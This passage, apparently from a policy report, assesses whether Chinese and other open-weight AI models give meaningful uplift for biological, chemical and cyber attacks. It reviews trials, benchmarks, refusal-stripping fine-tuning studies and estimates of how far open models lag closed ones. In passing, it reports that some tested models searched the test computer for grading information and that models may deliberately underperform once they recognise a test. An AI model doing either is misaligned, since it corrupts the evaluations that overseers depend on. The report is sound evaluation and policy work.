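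Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the study, including two outside the core sequence. They did this after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. They estimated that the models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no uplift (1) and a doubling (2).

Other results point to a modest benefit. With AI, 68.8% of participants completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task. Much of what beginners lack in a laboratory is probably easier to learn by watching someone.

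AI models help people much more with work on a computer than with laboratory work. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Because this ratio and the laboratory one measure different things, a digital result can't replace a test of physical work, and a model that does poorly in a laboratory test may still help with planning.

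Hong and colleagues' trial probably makes a real attack look easier in some ways and harder in others. It supplied the laboratory and materials, and obtaining these is often the hardest part for an attacker. But a determined group could take longer than eight weeks and include someone with training. The models tested date from mid-2025, and none was Chinese.

### What would "substantially" need?

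If the signatories in Beijing had defined a substantial increase as a doubling, Hong and colleagues' estimate still wouldn't settle whether the mid-2025 models crossed the line. The interval runs from well below 2 to above 2, so whoever had the burden of proof would fail, whether they had to show that the models crossed the line or that they didn't. With a limit of 3, a developer could have shown that the models stayed below it, at least for novices doing these tasks.

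A usable red line needs a numerical threshold and a rule about who bears the burden of proof. The Beijing statement put that burden on developers. Gupta and colleagues' rule in effect puts it on whoever claims the model is dangerous, because a model passes unless the trial finds a statistically significant increase. This makes a small, imprecise trial easier to pass than a large one.

Precise results require large trials. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were much lower, which left them only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, they would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

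A ratio also needs a starting rate. Tripling a one-in-a-million chance adds far less risk than tripling a one-in-ten chance, and if nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio can't be calculated. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore recommends first estimating the risk without AI, from historical frequencies and case studies, and then estimating what the models add. There have been few biological attacks, so the estimate for them will be rough.

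### Tasks that a model carries out alone

Novices may get little from a model because they use it badly, so another approach is to give the model software tools and a goal and let it work alone. Reflection AI used two such tasks from SecureBio. In one, the model designs DNA fragments that could later be joined into a longer sequence. In the other, it tries to get a sequence past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have beaten the median expert on both kinds of task.

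A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets. On the screening task, Reflection AI's model Beam averaged 27.9% across its attempts, but 51.6% when only the best of three attempts at each sequence counted. The best-of-three score is more relevant if an attacker can tell which attempt worked; otherwise, the average is a better guide.

These tests leave out physical steps, such as ordering DNA. Each task used only ten sequences, and three language models graded the screening attempts, including two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2. Some of the tested models, including Beam, also searched the test computer for information about how they would be graded. They found nothing useful, but the behaviour is a reason to be cautious about automatic scores. A model that recognises a test could also do worse on purpose, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026)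 warns that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

### Tests without safeguards

All these methods can understate the danger of an open-weight model if testers use it as published. Some benchmarks count refusals as wrong answers, which lowers the score of a model that could answer correctly once someone trained the refusals away. Excluding Beam's refusals on a test of advanced biology raised its accuracy only from 37.9% to 39.8%, but the difference could be large for a model that refuses more often.

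A worst-case test deals with this by removing the safeguards first. The testers may also train the model further on the dangerous subject, as a capable attacker might. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. It trained a version on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. The altered version did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and OpenAI judged that it might add slightly to what open-weight models could already do in biology.

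This is the fairest measure for open weights because it tests what people will be able to make of the model after release. But calling the result the "worst case" overstates it, because it depends on the testers' skill, data and budget, and someone may find a better training method a year after release. Testers also have to evaluate the altered model with another test, usually a benchmark or a computer task, so the result has all of that test's limits.

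### Why the baseline matters for open models

OpenAI's comparison with existing open models assessed marginal uplift, and Reflection AI used the same approach. Reflection AI rated Beam's risk as "Limited", which its framework defines as no material expansion of the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. As part of the evidence, it ran a 20-person trial of whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3 in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The sample was tiny, and comparing two models can't show how much either one helps beyond what people can do with the internet alone. If K3 were already over the red line, Beam could provide just as much help and still count as low-risk.

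Small steps added up in the bicycle example, and they multiply when uplift is measured as a ratio. Suppose developers may publish any model that raises the success rate by less than 50% over the best model already free to download. If eight releases in a row each raise it by 20%, all of them pass, but together they multiply the original success rate by 4.3. Since 153 people weren't enough to detect a doubling reliably, no affordable trial would be likely to detect a single 20% step.

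The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep", and GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* compares it to a frog in slowly heating water. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with other models as one useful measure, but it calls it a "slippery slope" to decide each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one.

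A good counterargument is that holding back a new model protects hardly anyone if an equally capable one is already free to download. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed historical baseline could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Both arguments are right, but they answer different questions. Comparing a new model with existing ones helps a developer decide whether withholding it would do any good. The Beijing red line is about how much AI increases people's abilities, and measuring that requires a baseline without AI, fixed at some date. Developers could report both figures. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, many policies currently don't make clear which baseline they use.

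### Saturated tests and missing details

Ho and Berg's review, published in June 2025, covered eight AI companies' biological tests. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models scored close to the maximum on most of the public benchmarks. A SecureBio researcher describes many biology tests as "pretty much saturated" in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. The virology test was still an exception in 2025. The best model scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' score but far enough from the maximum that the test could still distinguish better models from worse ones.

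Other tests were hard to judge because the companies said little about them. In one trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score. Taken literally, the threshold was 125%, and Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked companies' model reports against a list of reporting criteria. For one biological test, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 8 of 22 applicable criteria. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. Ho and Berg found no public information on whether DeepSeek or Alibaba had tested for biological risk.

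Companies can reasonably defend some of this, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help an attacker, and laboratory trials cost too much to repeat for every release. Ho and Berg accept both points but note that companies also withhold harmless details, such as how a test was scored. They also think Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its protections in May 2025 on imperfect evidence, since the tests could no longer rule out serious help to amateurs.

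Sceptics reply that bioweapons require hands-on skill and well-equipped laboratories, which hardly any of these tests cover. Ho and Berg agree that this is a gap, but many people already have access to such laboratories, and experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters. The review suggests running thorough laboratory trials regularly, perhaps every six months. That schedule suits closed models better than open-weight ones, which would need a trial before release.

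## What have tests found on help with biological and chemical weapons?

The strongest Chinese open-weight models beat the typical expert on tests of laboratory biology, and they answer sensitive biological questions more readily than American models. It is still unclear whether they would substantially help anyone build a biological weapon, because hardly any tests measure that. There is even less evidence on chemical weapons.

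### Anthropic's test of DeepSeek

An early warning about a Chinese model came from an American competitor, Anthropic. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025), a ChinaTalk podcast interview with the company's chief executive, came out on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after DeepSeek published R1. Amodei said that Anthropic's national-security tests include checking whether AI models can produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or can't easily find in textbooks. DeepSeek's model did worse than practically any other Anthropic had tested, he said, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating this information.

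Amodei complained mainly that DeepSeek's model didn't refuse to answer. A model can only fail a test of refusals if it can produce information worth withholding, so DeepSeek's model presumably produced some that was hard to find elsewhere. But Amodei didn't say how much it produced, how accurate the answers were, or whether other models could have produced as much if they hadn't refused.

In the interview, Amodei gave no scores, number of questions or grading method. He also didn't specify which model was tested, referring only to "the DeepSeek models" when the company had recently released both V3 and R1. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the test or compare its result with later ones.

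Amodei told Schneider, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," but he thought that models might become so later in 2025 or in 2026. He advised DeepSeek to take the risk seriously before then.

Amodei had reasons to emphasise the model's failings, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he used the same interview to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But he also played down the immediate danger, which did not help his case, and he did not blame open release. He said that the difference between open and closed models was somewhat overblown from a security perspective, and that a model's power mattered most. He had told the US Senate in 2023 that open-weight models were fine up to a certain scale.

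If he was right, DeepSeek's lack of refusals in early 2025 mattered mainly as a sign of how the company might release stronger models later. Refusals are a weak defence in an open-weight model anyway, and six months later OpenAI's researchers studied what a model can do without them. In the meantime, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that it couldn't rule out the yellow zone, its early-warning level, for most models on biological and chemical risks.

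### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one. They then compared it with three Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The study is mainly about OpenAI's model but is also one of the most detailed accounts of how much biological ability Chinese companies had already made freely available.

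The imagined attacker had expertise in training AI, a computing budget in the millions of dollars and the means to collect specialist data, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training system. Further training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without reducing its general capabilities. They trained another version further in biology and web browsing.

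They wanted to know whether the altered model reached the level that OpenAI calls "High". A model reaches this level in biology if it makes novices meaningfully more able to create known biological threats than they would be without it. This standard is closer to the popular version of the Beijing red line, which is about building weapons, than to the signed version, which is about designing them.

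OpenAI ran four biology tests itself. The table gives Wallace and colleagues' comparison of the altered gpt-oss with the Chinese models. The expert scores use different measures. The first is the share of questions on which the experts' most common answer was correct, the second is the 80th-percentile expert score, and the third is approximate.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss compared with Chinese models |
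|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Causes of failure in unpublished laboratory procedures | Not stated | Significantly better than its competitors |

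TroubleshootingBench was new, and it is probably the best of the four at separating understanding from recall, because it used unpublished procedures that models couldn't simply have memorised from the internet. Scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used themselves, then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong. The models had to work out the mistake.

SecureBio ran four more tests, on human pathogens, molecular biology, virology and advanced biology. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

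The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but the comparison favored it because OpenAI had given it extra training in biology and tested the Chinese models largely as published. OpenAI did bypass the Chinese models' refusals on the one test where they refused often. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the study therefore underestimates how capable an attacker could make the Chinese models.

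A fairer comparison uses the models as released, without browsing. On most of the tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched gpt-oss or came close. OpenAI relied on this result in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) when it considered whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. The company's safety advisers also concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach the High capability level even after malicious fine-tuning.

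### How much was already available in 2025?

By August 2025, people could already download most of the biological ability that gpt-oss offered, much of it in models from Chinese companies. OpenAI could reasonably argue that withholding gpt-oss would have protected few people. The argument is stronger because only gpt-oss was maliciously fine-tuned for the comparison, and the same training would presumably have raised the Chinese models' scores too.

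The absolute danger of the Chinese models is harder to judge. OpenAI had placed o3, its strong closed model, below High. The altered gpt-oss beat a version of o3 without refusals by one point on the test of tacit knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other three tests. The Chinese models as published generally did no better than the altered gpt-oss, so they were probably below High too. This inference depends on OpenAI's judgement about o3, and it is weaker for a Chinese model that someone had spent a large budget altering.

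Such a person would probably have gained something, though perhaps not much. Wallace and colleagues found that most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing its refusals and letting it browse. Neither step is specific to gpt-oss. The team also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much browsing would help a Chinese model. On this evidence, the largest gains come from better access to information, and an attacker needs much less than a complete research programme to get them.

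Even after training aimed specifically at finding errors in laboratory procedures, gpt-oss fell well short of the experts. Taking its most common answer over many attempts at the same question didn't help. This was its weakest area, and someone relying on it in a laboratory would eventually need to find out why an experiment had failed.

One result bears on the London signatories' proposal to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from training data. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. To see whether the halving had worked, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been reduced this way. The two did about equally well in biology, so cutting the amount of ordinary biology data seems to achieve little. This is not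 a good test of the London proposal, though, because the signatories want to remove a small body of dangerous knowledge completely, while OpenAI halved a large body of mostly harmless knowledge.

The study has other limits. Some scores were uncertain by several percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences between models. Most of the questions were harmless substitutes for steps in making a weapon, and no volunteers tried to carry out tasks with the models' help.

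OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it wanted to release gpt-oss. But its researchers acknowledged a weakness in a purely comparative argument, warning that a series of open releases could reach the High level even if no single one was a clear step up.

### Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2

An independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, found that it was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on dual-use tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. It refused far fewer CBRN requests than either. Amodei had made the same complaint about DeepSeek a year earlier, so the pattern wasn't limited to one Chinese company. Dual-use ability is only an indirect measure of uplift, though, and a result for CBRN as a whole doesn't show how a model does on biology or chemistry alone.

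Two organisations then tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June 2026. The first was the US government's CAISI, whose *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, included a private set of sensitive biological questions. CAISI recorded how often each model fully complied and how many relevant keywords its answers contained.

GLM-5.2 was considerably less cautious than the American models, complying more often and giving more detail. It complied somewhat less often than the other Chinese models in the test. Its developer, Z.ai, had endorsed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own for CAISI to compare.

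CAISI's biology test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy. A detailed wrong answer could score as high as a detailed correct one, although the wrong answer might waste an attacker's time. The result shows how readily GLM-5.2 answers but doesn't measure how much its answers help.

CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on, which gave them an advantage, and the Chinese models without filters, as they would run on a user's own machine. This is the right comparison for someone choosing between a hosted American model and a downloaded Chinese one, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training and how much from filters. CAISI also didn't test versions of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, so it described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

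The second organisation, the safety non-profit SaferAI, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks.

This seems to contradict CAISI's results, which imply that GLM-5.2 declined some biological questions. The results probably differ because the two organisations asked for different things. A dual-use task may look like ordinary research, whereas CAISI chose its questions because they were sensitive. CAISI saw a similar difference in hacking, where GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the tasks that involved developing an attack when no malicious purpose was given.

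A model that refuses no dual-use tasks hasn't necessarily failed, because most people who ask for help with virology are students and scientists. A model that refused them all would be useless for much medical research. But the developer of an open-weight model has to choose one policy for everybody, while the developer of a closed model can refuse the public and make exceptions for laboratories it has checked.

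Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that slightly weaker models are also a concern. The Next Web quotes him as saying, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." Hypothetically, suppose a closed model could correctly answer 80 of 100 dangerous questions but refuses 95% of them, whatever their difficulty. Its user gets 4 correct answers. A less capable open model that could answer 70 and refuses none gives its user all 70. In practice, the difference is smaller for users who can get past the closed model's refusals.

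So a lag of a few months offers little protection by itself. When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, it offers the same ability without most of the closed model's restrictions.

### General science scores

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 also gives scores on general science tests, including some for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These scores are easy to mistake for evidence about weapons. One test, GPQA Diamond, consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by specialists. Another is FrontierScience, from which CAISI used only the problems in the style of the international science olympiads.

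| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 90.4% | 73.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4% | 74.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 79.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.9% | 83.0% |

The scores are uncertain by 2 to 3 points, so the Chinese models are level with Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond. Their scores show a broad grasp of science, at about the level of a good graduate student. These results do not show uplift, because any model that can help a chemistry student will do well on both tests, which mix three sciences together and do not cover weapons or practical laboratory work.

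As with other benchmarks, a low score would be more informative than a high one, but the leading Chinese models no longer get low scores.

### Kimi K3 and its successors as the new baseline

The most detailed biology scores for newer Chinese models come from another competitor, Reflection AI, which compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models. The comparison included SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 questions about routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting experiments. The scoring is all-or-nothing, as in the virology test.

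A score of 33% beats the median expert answering questions in their own field. All 13 models scored at least 43.2%. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored highest, at 59.3% and 59.0%. Beam scored 48.5% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 47.7%.

With 200 questions, a score in this range is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so K3 and Qwen3.8 Max are effectively tied. Their lead over DeepSeek V4 Flash is probably too large to be chance. Chinese open-weight models therefore differ a good deal, and a finding about one may not apply to the others.

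Reflection AI treats the test as background because it covers basics that any molecular biologist needs. The company also tested each model without tools or web access, so the scores are probably lower than a real user would get.

Reflection AI found no significant difference between Beam and K3 in its 20-person planning trial, but a trial that small could only have detected a very large one. For example, if ten people had used each model and each person had either succeeded or failed, nine successes with one model and five with the other wouldn't have been a statistically significant difference.

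Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used only American models. The human evidence on Chinese models therefore addresses only whether Beam is worse than K3, a question that matters to Reflection AI. It does not show how much K3 helps compared with the internet alone, which is what matters for the red line.

### The gap in official testing

Government institutes are best placed to fill this gap, because they have specialists with access to sensitive information and don't sell models. Their published work on Chinese models has concentrated on hacking. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI covered only cyber capabilities. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes a test of the model's biological safeguards but not of its biological capability.

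There may be good reasons for this. Cyber tests are quicker to run and easier to grade, and a government might not want to advertise which free model best answers dangerous questions about pathogens. The institutes may also have biological results shared only with other officials or with the developers. But publishing only whether a model crossed a stated threshold would reveal very little to an attacker and would help outsiders judge whether a release was compatible with the red lines.

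Without such a finding, the best estimate is indirect. OpenAI began treating its own models as High in biology and chemistry with ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025. CAISI judges GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released five months after ChatGPT Agent. If GLM-5.2 is as capable in biology as it is overall, an open-weight Chinese model had probably passed OpenAI's level for High by June 2026. SaferAI's finding that the lag in biology is short supports this. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

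There are two serious objections. First, CAISI's overall measure comes from tests of software, mathematics, science and hacking, and a developer can do well on those while neglecting virology. Second, OpenAI's decision to treat a model as High is a judgement about what the model might do, not a measurement of people succeeding with its help. Hong and colleagues found no clear uplift from American models of mid-2025, though they couldn't rule out a doubling.

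On balance, the evidence indicates that the best Chinese open-weight models are above a reasonable early-warning threshold for biology. They surpass experts on several kinds of written test and lack the outer filters that American companies rely on. Under the scheme the Venice signatories proposed, a developer would have to submit a safety case before releasing a model above such a threshold. The evidence isn't enough to say that any of the models has crossed the Beijing red line, since showing that would require data on what people can do with them.

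### Chemical weapons

Much less is known about help with chemical weapons. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High on "biological and chemical" risk, but all eight of the tests that Wallace and colleagues describe were about biology. Amodei spoke only about biological weapons, and SaferAI's reported findings and CAISI's safeguards tests are about biology and hacking.

Reflection AI did assess chemical weapons separately and again rated the risk from Beam as "Limited". But that rating only compares Beam with similar open-weight models, several of them Chinese, and doesn't show how much help any of them can provide.

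Results from biology can't show how much a model would help with chemical weapons, because growing a living organism and making a toxic compound require different skills, equipment and materials. In a trial that Gupta and colleagues ran for Amazon, the same model exceeded the cut-off for radiological weapons but stayed below it for the other types, which suggests that results in one field may not predict results in another. A Chinese model could plausibly be more useful to a would-be chemical attacker than to a biological one, or less useful.

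## What have tests found on cyberattacks?

In tests, the best Chinese open-weight models have carried out whole cyberattacks without human help, but only on simulated networks that nobody was defending. Hackers have used a DeepSeek model to break into real organisations around the world, but a person chose the targets and directed the work. The cyber clause of the Beijing statement requires both autonomy and serious loss, and the evidence so far does not show both in the same attack.

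### Three kinds of test

The simplest test is a set of isolated hacking challenges. Each is a small program or website with a deliberate weakness, which the model has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of text. CAISI uses 285 difficult challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. UK AISI has its own narrow tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that require more than ten years' experience in security. These challenges don't test whether a model can combine its skills in a long attack.

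Another kind of test covers exploits, which are pieces of code that use a flaw in a program to attack the computer running it. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the official fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw, and it tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. According to CAISI, the test has 16 milestones. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The score is the share of milestones reached, so a model can score well without completing an exploit.

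The most realistic test is the cyber range. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 computers. An attack on it has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must do the rest alone. Of the three tests, this one comes closest to measuring what the Beijing clause means by "autonomously".

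### DeepSeek V4-Pro and CAISI's scale

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in April and put its success rate on the 285 challenges at 32%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%. V4-Pro matched GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The 32% is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4-Pro on only some of the challenges and inferred its results on the rest with a statistical model.

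CAISI adapted this statistical model from the analysis of school exams, with AI models in place of students and test tasks in place of exam questions. Every AI model gets an ability score and every task gets a difficulty score. The chance of success depends only on the difference between the two scores, and is 50% when they are equal. Each additional 200 points of ability roughly triples the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

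CAISI gave V4-Pro an overall score of 800, Opus 4.6 a score of 999 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. Based on these scores, if V4-Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 would solve it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. On a harder task that V4-Pro solves only 10% of the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 26% of the time.

These scores cover hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Overall, V4-Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months, the time between the two models' releases. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that aren't public, which are hard for a developer to train for.

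### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in July tests by UK AISI and CAISI, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. The best American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. K3's score can't be compared with V4-Pro's 32% on the hacking challenges because the tests are different.

K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. K3 could make progress with a flaw in Chrome's engine but couldn't use it to take control of the target.

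K3 did better on the range. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the entire attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of K3's true success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 45%. But even an unreliable model can be useful to someone with many targets. If the true rate is 10%, a person who tries it on ten similar networks has about a 65% chance of getting through at least one.

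Real networks are usually harder to attack than this test range, which has no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its designers also built in a path to the goal, which a real network may not have. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

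Other limits could make the results too low. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. An attacker could also run the model for longer than the testers did.

The Decoder suggests that K3 was weaker at hacking than at general tasks because of how it was trained. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so those answers would have taught K3 little about hacking. The test results fit this explanation but can't confirm the accusation. If the explanation is right, K3's weakness came from a gap in its training data, which a developer could fill.

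### GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash

K3 soon lost its lead among open-weight models. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. The model's official description, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all its gains to additional training of GLM-5.2's base model. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during this training and that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's results on exploit tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, according to a report in 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

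Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced in April but kept from the general public because of its hacking ability. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410. The difference could easily be due to chance.

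Anthropic's set-up may have differed from the one UK AISI and CAISI used for K3, but GLM-5.3's improvement over K3 is probably real. A model with GLM-5.3's 12% success rate would have less than a 1% chance of failing on all 41 flaws, as K3 did. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did not succeed in any.

Anthropic's researchers also used the model as a hacker might, finding previously unknown flaws in a browser's engine and combining them into a working exploit. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two publicly known flaws. That took eight hours of computing, $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention. The low cost matters because many organisations take weeks to install a fix after a flaw becomes public.

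Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the result supports Anthropic's decision to restrict its own model. But in an assessment of 17 September, CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their systems.

The security firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out longer attacks in 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment, as reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

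Irregular also found that models can rely on memorised code in tests of their ability to find flaws. The testers had inserted flaws into open-source code, but GLM-5.3 had memorised much of the original code in training and could compare the two versions to see what had changed. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It presumably helps much less with real software, where the flaw is usually in the version the model memorised. Closed models do this too, so the problem affects scores on flaw-finding tests in general.

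A test by the Israeli firm A Security avoided this problem by using newly created web applications, each containing 14 flaws. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash found 93% of them in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The difference is one flaw in 14. V4.1-Flash's low cost is more notable, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models.

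This result doesn't make V4.1-Flash the best hacking model. A Security gave every model the same 100 leads, so the models didn't do all the searching themselves, and the costs leave out the work of finding those leads. The comparison included no closed models from Anthropic. Flaws in web applications are also probably much easier to exploit than flaws in a browser engine.

Ding and Anderson say that Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it, but they give no test scores showing by how much.

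### How far behind are the open models?

The capability lag is the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. During this time, defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI gave GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks and ten runs on its cyber range.

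Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3, using an index of hacking tests from the research group Epoch AI. The Straits Times reports that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, puts the same model's lag at around four months. The table compares the estimates.

| Tester | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
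| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| NIST (CAISI's parent) | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag doesn't contradict UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months. CAISI's estimate covers only V4-Pro, across five subjects, while UK AISI tested only hacking and included GLM-5.2, a stronger model released two months later. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show that the lag varies by subject. The model matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 in hacking and the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall.

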